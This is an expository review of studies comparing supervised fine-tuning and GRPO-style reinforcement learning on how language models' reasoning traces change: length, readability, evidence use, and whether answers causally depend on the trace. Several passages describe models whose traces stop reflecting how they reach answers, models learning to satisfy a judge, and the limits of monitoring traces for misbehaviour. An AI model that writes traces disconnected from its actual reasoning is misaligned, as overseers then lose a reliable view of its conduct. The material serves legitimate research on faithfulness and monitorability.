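The researchers also split each trace into sentences, converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster is a node in a graph and represents one kind of step, such as an interim summary. Each trace is a path through these nodes, and all the traces a model writes for a problem are combined into one graph.

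They then ranked the nodes by how often traces visit them and fitted a line:

log₁₀(visit frequency) = α − β × rank

A larger β means that a few steps account for more of the visits. Reinforcement learning multiplied β by about 2.5, and SFT cut it to about a third. If β started at 0.02, a step 50 places down the ranking would get a tenth as many visits as the top step. The same drop would take 20 places after reinforcement learning and 150 after SFT. Rankings by a step's number of links, and by how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, also became steeper after reinforcement learning and flatter after SFT.

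Length probably contributes here too. The SFT models wrote much longer traces, which have more sentences and so more chances to reach rare nodes. The pattern held each time the researchers changed the number of clusters, the distance measure or the model that encodes the sentences, but none of these checks controls for length.

Both methods also made loops more common among small groups of nodes, which the paper interprets as a sign of backtracking and verification. The loops are weak evidence of either, because the graph pools many traces. If one trace goes from A to B, another from B to C and a third from C to A, the pooled graph contains a loop even though no trace returned to an earlier node.

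After reinforcement learning, a model visited much the same nodes, or reasoning steps, as before, at roughly similar rates. SFT changed the pattern of visits considerably, as one would expect of a model that had learned another model's way of writing.

### How far each method moves a model

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, looked for the same contrast in a model's probabilities and parameters. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on about 91,000 school-level mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and kept as many settings the same as they could.

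At 20 points during training, researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from their starting values on a set of mathematics problems with written solutions. The probabilities moved early and far under SFT before levelling off, whereas under GRPO they moved gradually and levelled off much closer to their starting values. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most. These matrices help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. SFT made larger changes overall, including in middle layers that earlier work had linked to factual recall.

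The test scores roughly match this pattern. GRPO modestly raised the score on MATH-500 and slightly lowered it on GSM8K, while SFT moved both scores further in the same directions. SFT also lowered scores more than GRPO on most tests of factual knowledge, though not on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers froze parts of the model during training to test whether changes in the layers linked to facts caused these losses, but the results were inconclusive.

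The main weakness of the comparison is that the two methods used different learning rates. SFT needed about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to work well and GRPO about 1 × 10⁻⁶. Because the learning rate sets the size of each update, this fifty-fold difference could by itself produce larger changes under SFT. When Rajani and colleagues raised GRPO's learning rate, training became unstable and the model scored below its starting point. They call their evidence preliminary. The larger changes could also come from the SFT training text, since DeepSeek-R1's traces are far from anything OLMo would write. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning at the same learning rate as SFT would show how much of the change came from the unfamiliar text.

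### Phrases under a length penalty

Counts of planning and checking phrases seem to offer a more direct view of structure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, tracked three groups of phrases while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to write less. Their method adds a length penalty to DAPO. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and an answer longer than the target loses

λ × (length / target − 1)

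With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The algorithm raises λ when the average answer is longer than the target and lowers it when the average is shorter. Wrong answers earn the minimum reward of −1 whatever their length, so the penalty directly affects only correct answers.

The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper. The last two are the counts divided by the average length, which fell from about 16,900 to 6,200 tokens.

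| Phrases | Per answer, start | Per answer, end | Per 1,000 tokens, start | Per 1,000 tokens, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary ("so", "therefore") | 63.5 | about 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Rethinking ("wait", "recheck") | 9.38 | 3.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Planning ("first", "step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

As the model's reasoning became shorter, rethinking phrases became slightly more frequent per token, and only planning phrases declined relative to length. Li and colleagues conclude that the model cut redundant reflection and kept what it needed, but it cut rethinking phrases no faster than everything else. They suggest that planning became more implicit, although the model may simply have stopped numbering its steps.

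These figures don't isolate the effect of GRPO, because every run in the study combined the correctness reward with a fixed or adjustable length penalty. In the quantum field theory experiment, which used GRPO without a length penalty, backtracking per token hardly changed. A terser starting model would also have had fewer of these phrases to lose.

### Departures from ordinary language

A trace can also become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that RLVR permits unlimited departure from human language and that SFT does not. They define language drift as

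LD = average over questions x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where z is a trace, y is an answer, P is the probability that a person would write them, and π is the probability that the model would.

In RLVR, the reward does not depend on the trace. An extreme model could always write the trace people are least likely to write and then give the most likely correct answer. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, but drift from human language grows without limit. In SFT, each version of the model must fit the examples at least as well as the one before, so it can't make them arbitrarily improbable. Because the examples are a fixed distance from human language, the model's distance is also bounded.

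The proofs assume a reward based only on the final answer, a finite vocabulary, finite lengths, and a non-zero probability for every possible text. They also treat any sequence of models whose reward never falls as an RLVR run. In practice, GRPO moves in small steps from text the model already writes, often with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. It may never come near the extreme case. SFT's limit is finite but could be very high if the examples were hard to read. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

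The definition also counts a loss of variety as language drift, even when the text stays readable. LD grows without limit whenever the model stops writing something that people would write, so a model that solved every problem in the same clear English sentences would show unlimited drift. By this measure, the loss of alternative paths that Matsutani and colleagues observed is language drift.

A third theorem states that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though the reduction may be tiny. For example, if people answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, a model that writes exactly the traces people write but answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time has a drift of only 0.37. At 99.9999 percent accuracy, its drift is about 1.06. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come from the answers alone, but they argue that if a trace leads people to a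 wrong answer and the model to a right one, its meaning must have changed. They have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

Their experiment tests the narrower hypothesis that drift appears when the task is new to the model. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, by SFT on its written solutions and by DAPO, with five random seeds for each. To measure readability, they cut each trace at ten points and asked three small chat models to predict its final answer without seeing the question. A negative gap in the table means traces were harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT.

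| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Gap, best versions | Gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The accuracy before training includes cases where a model answered correctly and then invented more questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and theirs were the only traces that became harder to follow. This supports the hypothesis, but with three models and one dataset, something else about Qwen could explain the difference.

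The test may also penalize traces for the order of their contents. In one published example, the RLVR model restates how many customers bought DVDs before it multiplies anything, while the SFT model starts calculating in its first sentence. Halfway through, the RLVR trace contains less information about the answer, although both traces are easy to read. Some RLVR traces in other examples are confused, however. One calls the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog", and another writes "2 − 25 = 23".

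Sullivan and Koller also tested how well models could predict answers from the traces of models trained with other seeds. For Llama and Gemma, these predictions were less accurate among RLVR models than among SFT models, so each RLVR run seems to have produced its own reasoning patterns. SFT models have an advantage in this test because they all learned from the same written solutions.

### Shorter, narrower and harder to read

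The length of a model's reasoning, the variety of its solution paths and its readability can change independently. A model that writes the same 5,000-token solution every time produces long traces but follows only one path. A solution such as "36/2 = 18, 54" is short but may be cryptic to someone who hasn't seen the question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer and became less readable, switching between English and Chinese. In most of Sullivan and Koller's published Llama examples, the RLVR trace is also longer than the SFT trace.

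The training method alone doesn't determine how readable a model's reasoning is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical passages before returning to a coherent final answer, while Claude models were more legible. Language mixing doesn't always come from reinforcement learning, either. Because of language mixing, Matsutani and colleagues told all four of their 1.5B models, including the base and SFT versions, to answer only in English.

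Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to reason in a language other than the question's. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that traces drift toward the dominant language of pretraining as reasoning improves, and that rewarding the intended language reduces this drift but somewhat lowers performance. A reader who doesn't know English can't follow an English trace on a Korean question, even if the trace is clear.

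### Waste or necessary steps

A shorter trace may have left out a second check of 36/2 = 18, or the calculation itself. Accuracy is an indirect test of which kind of step was lost, because removing unnecessary steps shouldn't lower it. In the LEASH study, the 1.5B model's traces became 63 percent shorter on average over four mathematics competitions, and accuracy rose from 33.1 to 33.9 percent, so evidently much of what the model had been writing was unnecessary.

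Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a stronger model, had less to spare. The table shows its results with a target of 8,000 tokens.

| Test | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −28% | 74.0 → 73.9% |
| GPQA | −31% | 65.8 → 64.6% |
| AMC 2023 | −44% | 93.8 → 91.1% |
| AIME 2024 | −37% | 80.8 → 76.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | −40% | 52.9 → 46.0% |
| AIME 2025 | −34% | 74.6 → 66.5% |

Traces shrank the most on AMC, but accuracy fell by only 2.7 points there, compared with 8.1 points on AIME 2025. The AMC problems are easier, so the traces probably contained more unnecessary checking that could be cut, whereas on the harder competitions the same pressure removed work the model needed. With a looser target of 12,000 tokens, traces were still 26 percent shorter, and average accuracy on the four competitions fell only from 75.5 to 74.6 percent.

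## Whether the reasoning draws on the evidence supplied

Researchers use words like "grounded" and "faithful" for three different properties of a reasoning trace: whether the supplied passage supports it, whether it is true, and whether it agrees with the model's answer. A gain in one study may therefore have no bearing on another. Suppose a passage wrongly dates the start of the French Revolution to 1798. A trace that repeats this date is false, even though the passage supports it. A trace that argues for the correct date, 1789, lacks that support. If the model then answers 1798, its answer also disagrees with its trace, and would do so whichever date was right.

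### Rewarding the choice of evidence

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, rewarded a model directly for finding the right evidence. Each question came with 10 or 20 numbered paragraphs, of which typically two to four contained the necessary facts. The model had to list the useful paragraphs, then write its reasoning, then give a short answer. The researchers call the method TRACE and train with GRPO on a reward with four parts:

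- **Format:** 1 point if the three parts of the response appear in the right order.
- **Answer:** 1 point for an exact match with the known answer.
- **Evidence:** 1 point if the list matches the labelled paragraphs exactly, 0.5 if it contains at least one of them but is not exact, and 0 otherwise.
- **Bonus:** 10 points if the other three parts are all perfect.

A perfect response earns 13 points. A response with the right answer but one paragraph missing from its list earns 2.5. A model can easily get the half point for partial evidence by listing every paragraph, but the bonus makes the exact list worth far more.

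After training, the evidence score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 68.3 to 91.3 out of 100 on HotpotQA, where most questions need two paragraphs. On MuSiQue, a harder set, it rose from 48.4 to 59.5. Partial matches earn half marks, so as few as 19 percent of the MuSiQue lists could have been exact after training.

The researchers also trained a version without the bonus and tested it on HotpotQA at several points. The last column below is the sum of the three remaining parts of the reward, calculated from the test scores.

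| Training step | Exact answers | Format | Evidence | Average reward, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.4% | 99.4 | 86.2 | 2.44 |
| 50 | 58.8% | 95.6 | 81.9 | 2.36 |
| 75 | 58.2% | 91.0 | 29.5 | 1.79 |
| 95 | 60.4% | 86.0 | 13.6 | 1.60 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus keeps the model from taking shortcuts. But a shortcut should raise the reward, and here the reward fell by a third. It seems more likely that training broke down, even though the right list of paragraphs was still rewarded as much as the right answer. Whatever the cause, the model answered slightly more questions correctly while its lists became almost worthless, so accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model has named the right evidence.

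The evidence score also depends only on the list, so a model could name the right paragraphs, ignore them in its reasoning, and still receive the full score.

### Rewarding each supported step

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, check every sentence of the trace. Their questions also need facts from several documents, but some are unanswerable because a necessary document is missing, and the correct response is then "I don't know". Training works as follows:

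1. Before training, the researchers measure how often the model responds correctly (x) and how often it gives a wrong answer (y). In the remaining cases it declines a question it could have answered.
2. During training, a correct response earns +y, an unnecessary "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −x.
3. GRPO turns these rewards into group-relative advantages.
4. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares each sentence with the facts needed for the answer. If the question is when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, those facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that Mercury died in 1991.
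5. If a response has a positive advantage, only its supported sentences receive credit. Otherwise, only its unsupported sentences receive blame.

Step 2 discourages guessing. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded correctly to 59.2 percent of the MuSiQue test questions and gave wrong answers to 16.3 percent. At those rates, a correct response earns 0.163 and a wrong one loses 0.592, so answering is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 78 percent chance of being right. Under ordinary GRPO, unsupported sentences can gain credit when a guess happens to be right, and Step 5 prevents this.

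During training with FaithRL, the share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent. Ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve this share, yet it raised average accuracy on three test sets from 67.8 to 82.8 percent, about the same as FaithRL's 82.4 percent.

FaithRL cut wrong answers to 7.3 percent, compared with 14.4 percent under ordinary GRPO. Most of this drop came from the reward for the final response, which alone cut the rate to 8.8 percent, although accuracy was lower, at 79.8 percent.

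The same Llama model supplied both the training signal and the measurement, so the rise in supported steps may partly reflect the trained model learning what this judge accepts. In a separate check in the paper, with the same judge and 39,876 questions, the number of traces that used all the necessary facts rose from 10,288 to 15,392, but the number in which every step was faithful to the supplied context fell from 14,355 to 10,208. Traces that use more facts may have more steps that can be unfaithful, which could explain the fall.

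Gui and colleagues also tested both models on mathematics, using reference solutions as the evidence. The table's last two columns show the paper's step counts divided by the number of questions.

| Test | Supported steps, GRPO | Supported steps, FaithRL | Steps per answer, GRPO | Steps per answer, FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| MATH-500 | 45.2% | 52.3% | 6.4 | 4.2 |

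The FaithRL model reasoned in fewer steps than the model trained with an ordinary reward, and a larger share of its steps were supported. Some researchers expect this combination from reinforcement learning, but both models were trained with reinforcement learning. The measure also penalizes valid solutions whose steps differ from the reference.

The paper reports a larger gain for correct answers on GSM8K, from 52.3 to 68.3 percent. Those percentages are the number of supported steps in correct answers divided by the number of steps in all answers, so higher accuracy raises them even if the reasoning stays the same. Among only the steps in correct answers, the supported share rose from 72.7 to 79.5 percent.

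### Rewarding only the answer

Rewarding vision-language models for correct answers can make their answers less consistent with their reasoning traces. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on counting, spatial and geometry questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a small component for format. A language-model judge rated a response as faithful if its answer matched the conclusion of its trace. As training went on, accuracy rose and faithfulness generally fell, even on prompts with nothing misleading in them.

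The researchers also added false captions to the prompts, such as a statement that the right side of an object faces the camera when it does not. In another test, they began a model's trace with a false statement and let the model continue. Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of five published reinforcement-learning models. One of these was VLAA-Thinker, which Chen and colleagues had trained with GRPO in the study where they praised such models for concise and effective traces. The probability VLAA-Thinker gave to the correct answer fell close to zero when its trace began with a false statement.

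A model whose trace and answer often disagree can still be using the image. If the trace repeats a false statement and the answer is still correct, the model may well have relied on the image for its answer. The published models that best resisted misleading text were also the ones whose traces and answers disagreed most often. Their traces are still an unreliable guide to what the models saw.

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first altered 40 percent of the counting and spatial prompts during training by adding captions or opening statements that were sometimes true and sometimes false. The model became much better at resisting false captions, but agreement between trace and answer still declined. The second remedy rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and matched the trace, which helped preserve agreement. But when the two were combined, the model learned to earn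 the reward easily by following the helpful captions and openings, and did not learn to tell true statements from false ones. Results also varied greatly between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets. None of these runs had an SFT counterpart.

Four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, resisted false text better, and their traces agreed with their answers more often. They still made mistakes, and one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. Their results suggest that the problem is not inherent in the task, but can't be attributed to a particular training method because neither company fully discloses how it trained these models.

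### Two measures of faithfulness that disagree

Mohammadi and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO, which trains on preference pairs, using GSM8K problems. Their GRPO reward also covered format and consistent use of numbers. After GRPO, a model with 14 billion parameters scored higher than one with 1.5 billion, both on entailment (0.491 versus 0.476) and on a judge's score (0.748 versus 0.120). The study has no untrained baseline, so we cannot tell whether GRPO raised either score.

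| Model size | Accuracy, GRPO / DPO | Entailment, GRPO / DPO | Judge, GRPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.0% / 31.5% | 0.476 / 0.313 | 0.120 / 0.134 |
| 3B | 5.5% / 16.5% | 0.197 / 0.150 | 0.079 / 0.074 |
| 7B | 72.0% / 43.5% | 0.470 / 0.209 | 0.374 / 0.250 |
| 14B | 75.5% / 74.0% | 0.491 / 0.314 | 0.748 / 0.576 |

The entailment score is nearly the same for a GRPO model that is right a quarter of the time and one that is right three quarters of the time. This is odd, because a trace that reaches the wrong number can hardly imply the reference explanation. The entailment model may be responding to similar wording or layout. The judge's score tracks accuracy more closely, but it doubled between the 7B and 14B GRPO models while accuracy rose by only 3.5 points.

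Larger models are hardly more faithful by the entailment score, but far more faithful by the judge's ratings. Neither measure directly tests whether the trace draws on the facts in the question. The best evidence for GRPO comes from the 14B models, where GRPO and DPO are almost equally accurate and GRPO scores higher on both measures. However, this comparison is with DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, it uses 200 test questions, and the two methods were trained on different examples.

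### Taking the evidence away

Another approach is to remove the evidence and see whether the model can still answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent correctly on ARC, a school science test on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

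Some of this success came from superficial clues. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the four options, picked the engine because it was the one item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

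More often, the traces showed models recalling facts, ruling out false options or guessing what the question had been. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one. The options therefore contain evidence, so a model that answers correctly without the question has not necessarily cheated.

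The same paper includes a small comparison of SFT and GRPO, both starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Without the question, both trained models beat chance, and GRPO did not do much better than SFT. GRPO brought a larger improvement when the question was present, which suggests that its reasoning made some use of the question. But the SFT model learned to answer directly, without a reasoning trace, so the experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning as much as it compares the two training methods. Balepur and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

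For questions about pictures, the equivalent test is to replace the picture with a blank image. In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model in spatial reasoning, first with SFT on 22,000 traces from Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with ordinary GRPO. When given blank images, the model sometimes gave the same answer, and its uncertainty rose and fell in much the same pattern along the trace. They took this as a sign that the model was relying on the wording of the question or on biases in the dataset.

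Their remedy is a penalty that applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without the picture. Let s be the similarity of the two uncertainty patterns, from 0 to 1. Above 0.4, the penalty is

0.1 × (s − 0.4) / 0.6

so a similarity of 0.85 costs 0.075, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Li and colleagues report that the penalized model depended more on the image and was also more accurate. However, the penalty acts on a pattern of uncertainty, and a model could change that pattern without looking at the picture any more closely. Matching answers can also be a coincidence, since a model that guesses between two options will repeat its answer half the time. And GRPO started from the SFT model, so this is not a head-to-head comparison.

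### SFT and GRPO on the same questions

*CEDAR-GRPO* has the matched comparison that these studies lack, between GRPO and SFT on synthetic traces. It also measures how traces use evidence. Its full reward is the average of three scores:

- **Correctness:** 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Coverage:** the share of the details in the question that the explanation accounts for, according to a judge.
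- **Direction:** 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backward, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

A correct answer whose trace accounts for two of three details and has a mixed direction earns (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average coverage was 33.1 percent before training, 39.1 percent after GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, and 52.9 percent after GRPO with the full reward. The direction scores were 0.21, 0.16 and 0.60, respectively. Rewarding correctness alone improved coverage a little, whereas in FaithRL it brought no meaningful gain in supported steps.

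The two measures differ because coverage does not penalize invented facts. In one of the paper's examples, a man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a penny or on a shooting star. In the trace from correctness-only GRPO, tall buildings blocked the sky, so he must have seen the star reflected in the water. This explanation covers both the fountain and the whistling, but the buildings are not in the question.

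Averaged over 11 tests, SFT left answer accuracy about 0.4 points below the starting point in both models tried, while correctness-only GRPO raised it by 5.9 and 3.8 points. This favors GRPO on accuracy, at least over SFT on these synthetic traces. There are coverage and direction figures for the starting model and the two GRPO versions but not for the SFT model, so it is unclear which method produced reasoning that made better use of the evidence.

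The other studies have similar gaps.

| Study | What it measured | What it compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Paragraphs the model listed | Answers only |
| Gui and colleagues | Support for each step | Answers only |
| *CEDAR-GRPO* | Details the trace accounts for | Answers only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agreement between trace and answer | Nothing, in its own training runs |
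| Mohammadi and colleagues | Entailment and a judge's score | Nothing |
| Balepur and colleagues | Answers without the question | Answers from an SFT model that wrote no traces |
| Li and colleagues | Answers and uncertainty with a blank image | GRPO as a second stage after SFT |

None of these seven studies directly compares how well SFT and GRPO traces use the same supplied evidence. The quantum field theory experiment comes closest, because it counted factual errors after both methods and found little difference. However, it examined only wrong answers and facts the model had to recall.

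In the retrieval study, an SFT model that wrote out its reasoning gave exact answers to 34.9 percent of questions on average, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. This difference does not show which model relied more on the right paragraphs, since accuracy and evidence scores moved in opposite directions when the researchers removed the bonus. A direct test would be fairly simple, because the datasets already label the necessary paragraphs. Researchers could include the correct list of paragraphs in every SFT example, train a second copy of the model with TRACE on the same questions, and score both models on their lists and on how well each later reasoning step is supported.

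## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and what an overseer can learn from it

A reasoning trace can be accurate, readable and well supported by the evidence without affecting the answer, because the answer may be fixed before the model writes the first word. This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that such monitoring requires the trace to share some information with the output, and add that this is not enough, since the monitor may fail to extract that information.

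### Cutting, editing and replacing

Researchers test whether the answer causally depends on the trace by altering the trace. In the bridge example, the model calculates that lorries were kept away from 1978 to 1985, or 7 years. Researchers could cut the trace after "1978" and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is still 7, it didn't depend on the rest of the trace. They could also change 1985 to 1990 and see whether the answer becomes 12, or replace the whole trace with one that another model wrote.

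These tests can give different results for the same model. A model may follow an edited trace even though it could have answered correctly without one. Deleting a single sentence can also fail to show that the model relies on a fact if another sentence repeats it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a cutting test for their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):

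CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace. pₖ is the probability of the model's eventual answer if it has to answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a trace has four steps, each treated as a single token.

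| Cut after step | Probability of the final answer | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 (full trace) | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is 0.36. If the probability had been 0.9 from the first step, CIR would be zero. Checking also lowers the score. Four more steps that left the probability at 0.9 would halve the score to 0.18, although the first four steps mattered just as much.

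The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete every occurrence of the answer from the trace, then ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the question is how many eggs are whole if a box holds 6 rows of 7 and 5 break. The trace "6 × 7 = 42, then take away 5" leads to 37 either way, so it scores 1. "Multiply the rows and subtract the broken ones" leads to 37 only with the question, so it scores 0. A complete but mistaken trace can also score 1, because SR does not measure correctness.

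### Forty tasks under GRPO

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned 3B Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 puzzles and exercises, such as rotating a matrix, solving small sudokus and simplifying fractions. They used GRPO with a reward for the final answer and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where cutting the trace hardly changed the model's answer. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

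Some of the traces became very short, as in the audio study. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trace of a 3B Llama model that the researchers also trained became "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. On matrix problems, the 3B Qwen model's traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate matrices. In a 1.5B Qwen model, longer traces tended to have higher CIR (a correlation of 0.70) and higher SR (0.59). A short trace after reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model has stopped using the trace to reach its answer.

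As a control, the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately, with otherwise identical settings. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 points less accurate than the control. On tasks where either score ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that low scores identify traces the model doesn't need, since the control comparison uses only accuracy.

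The paper reports that CIR and SR rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That threshold is not a strict rule, since both scores also rose on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11 to 56 percent. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Unlike many of the puzzles, those problems probably require written intermediate steps. Model size also mattered, as most tasks ended with low scores in the 1.5B model, whereas SR generally rose in the 7B model.

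### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues then gave the model a little SFT before GRPO on eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero. The SFT covered only the traces, which came from OpenAI's o3-mini, and not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after GRPO.

| Example traces before GRPO | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
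| 512 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Both scores fell during GRPO when the model had no prior SFT, but rose under the same reward when it did. Final accuracy was also higher after SFT, at roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30 percent without any. GRPO can only reinforce traces that the model sometimes writes, and the model apparently wrote few useful ones for these tasks until SFT supplied a pattern. Part of the gain in SR came directly from the examples, because the researchers had asked o3-mini to write them so that a verifier could follow each step.

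The other repair, which needs no examples, adds either SR or CIR to the reward for a correct answer. Each addition generally raised both scores and left final accuracy about the same. A model could have earned the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. A model can also raise its CIR without reasoning any better, by becoming less able to answer early.

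### Reasoning as an executable graph

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result for GRPO. Their models write a graph of calculations instead of prose. If a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, one node holds 48, another halves it and a third adds the two. A program can run the graph to find exactly what answer the written reasoning implies. The researchers trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with SFT on such graphs, then with GRPO.

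For the intervention test, the model also writes an answer after the graph. The researchers check whether that answer matches the result of running the graph. They then edit a node or an operation, ask again, and check whether the new answer matches the result of running the edited graph. A model passes the strict test on a question only if both answers match. Averaged over the four models, the pass rate on MATH rose from 21.4 percent after SFT to 40.2 percent after GRPO. On iGSM, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems, it rose from 44.0 to 48.2 percent, and on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, from 49.4 to 52.4 percent.

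The paper concludes that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after GRPO, but the separate scores for two of the models suggest a more limited conclusion.

| Model and test | Matches own graph, SFT → GRPO | Matches edited graph, SFT → GRPO | Both, SFT → GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, iGSM | 77.2 → 97.7% | 67.5 → 65.7% | 43.0 → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, iGSM | 86.6 → 90.4% | 60.3 → 64.7% | 47.8 → 48.3% |
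| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 35.2 → 87.5% | 44.9 → 47.1% | 18.3 → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 54.3 → 69.0% | 52.1 → 54.1% | 30.5 → 37.6% |

Agreement with the edited graph barely changed. Most of the improvement came from agreement with the model's own, unedited graph. GRPO had directly rewarded that agreement with up to 3 points per answer, and a model can achieve it by working out the answer separately and writing a graph that fits.

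On one dataset, the model's answers often contradicted its graphs. The researchers changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs in a set of school problems and explained the new meanings in the prompt. For example, "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2", so a problem that ends by adding 48 and 24 would have the answer 70. After GRPO, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct new result 44.3 percent of the time, but its written answers were correct only 0.2 percent of the time, and 42.0 percent of them matched the original answer key. The model had evidently memorized the old answers and wrote them even when its graph gave a different result. No model passed the strict test on this dataset, after either SFT or GRPO.

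Differences in training and tasks may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Senatorov and colleagues ran GRPO after SFT, the order in which Yu and colleagues also saw dependence rise. Senatorov's format required the model to write out each operation, and the reward included agreement between graph and answer. In the other study, many tasks could be solved without written steps, and the main runs rewarded only the final result and didn't restrict what the model wrote in the trace. GRPO seems to preserve or strengthen dependence when the task needs the steps and the model can already write them.

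In the graph study's iGSM results, models trained by SFT on ordinary written solutions averaged 195 tokens, while models trained by GRPO to reason in free text averaged 853. With graphs, outputs were shorter after GRPO, averaging 251 tokens compared with 578 after SFT. In each format the shorter outputs were also more accurate, so long failed attempts may explain some of the difference.

### Comparing finished models

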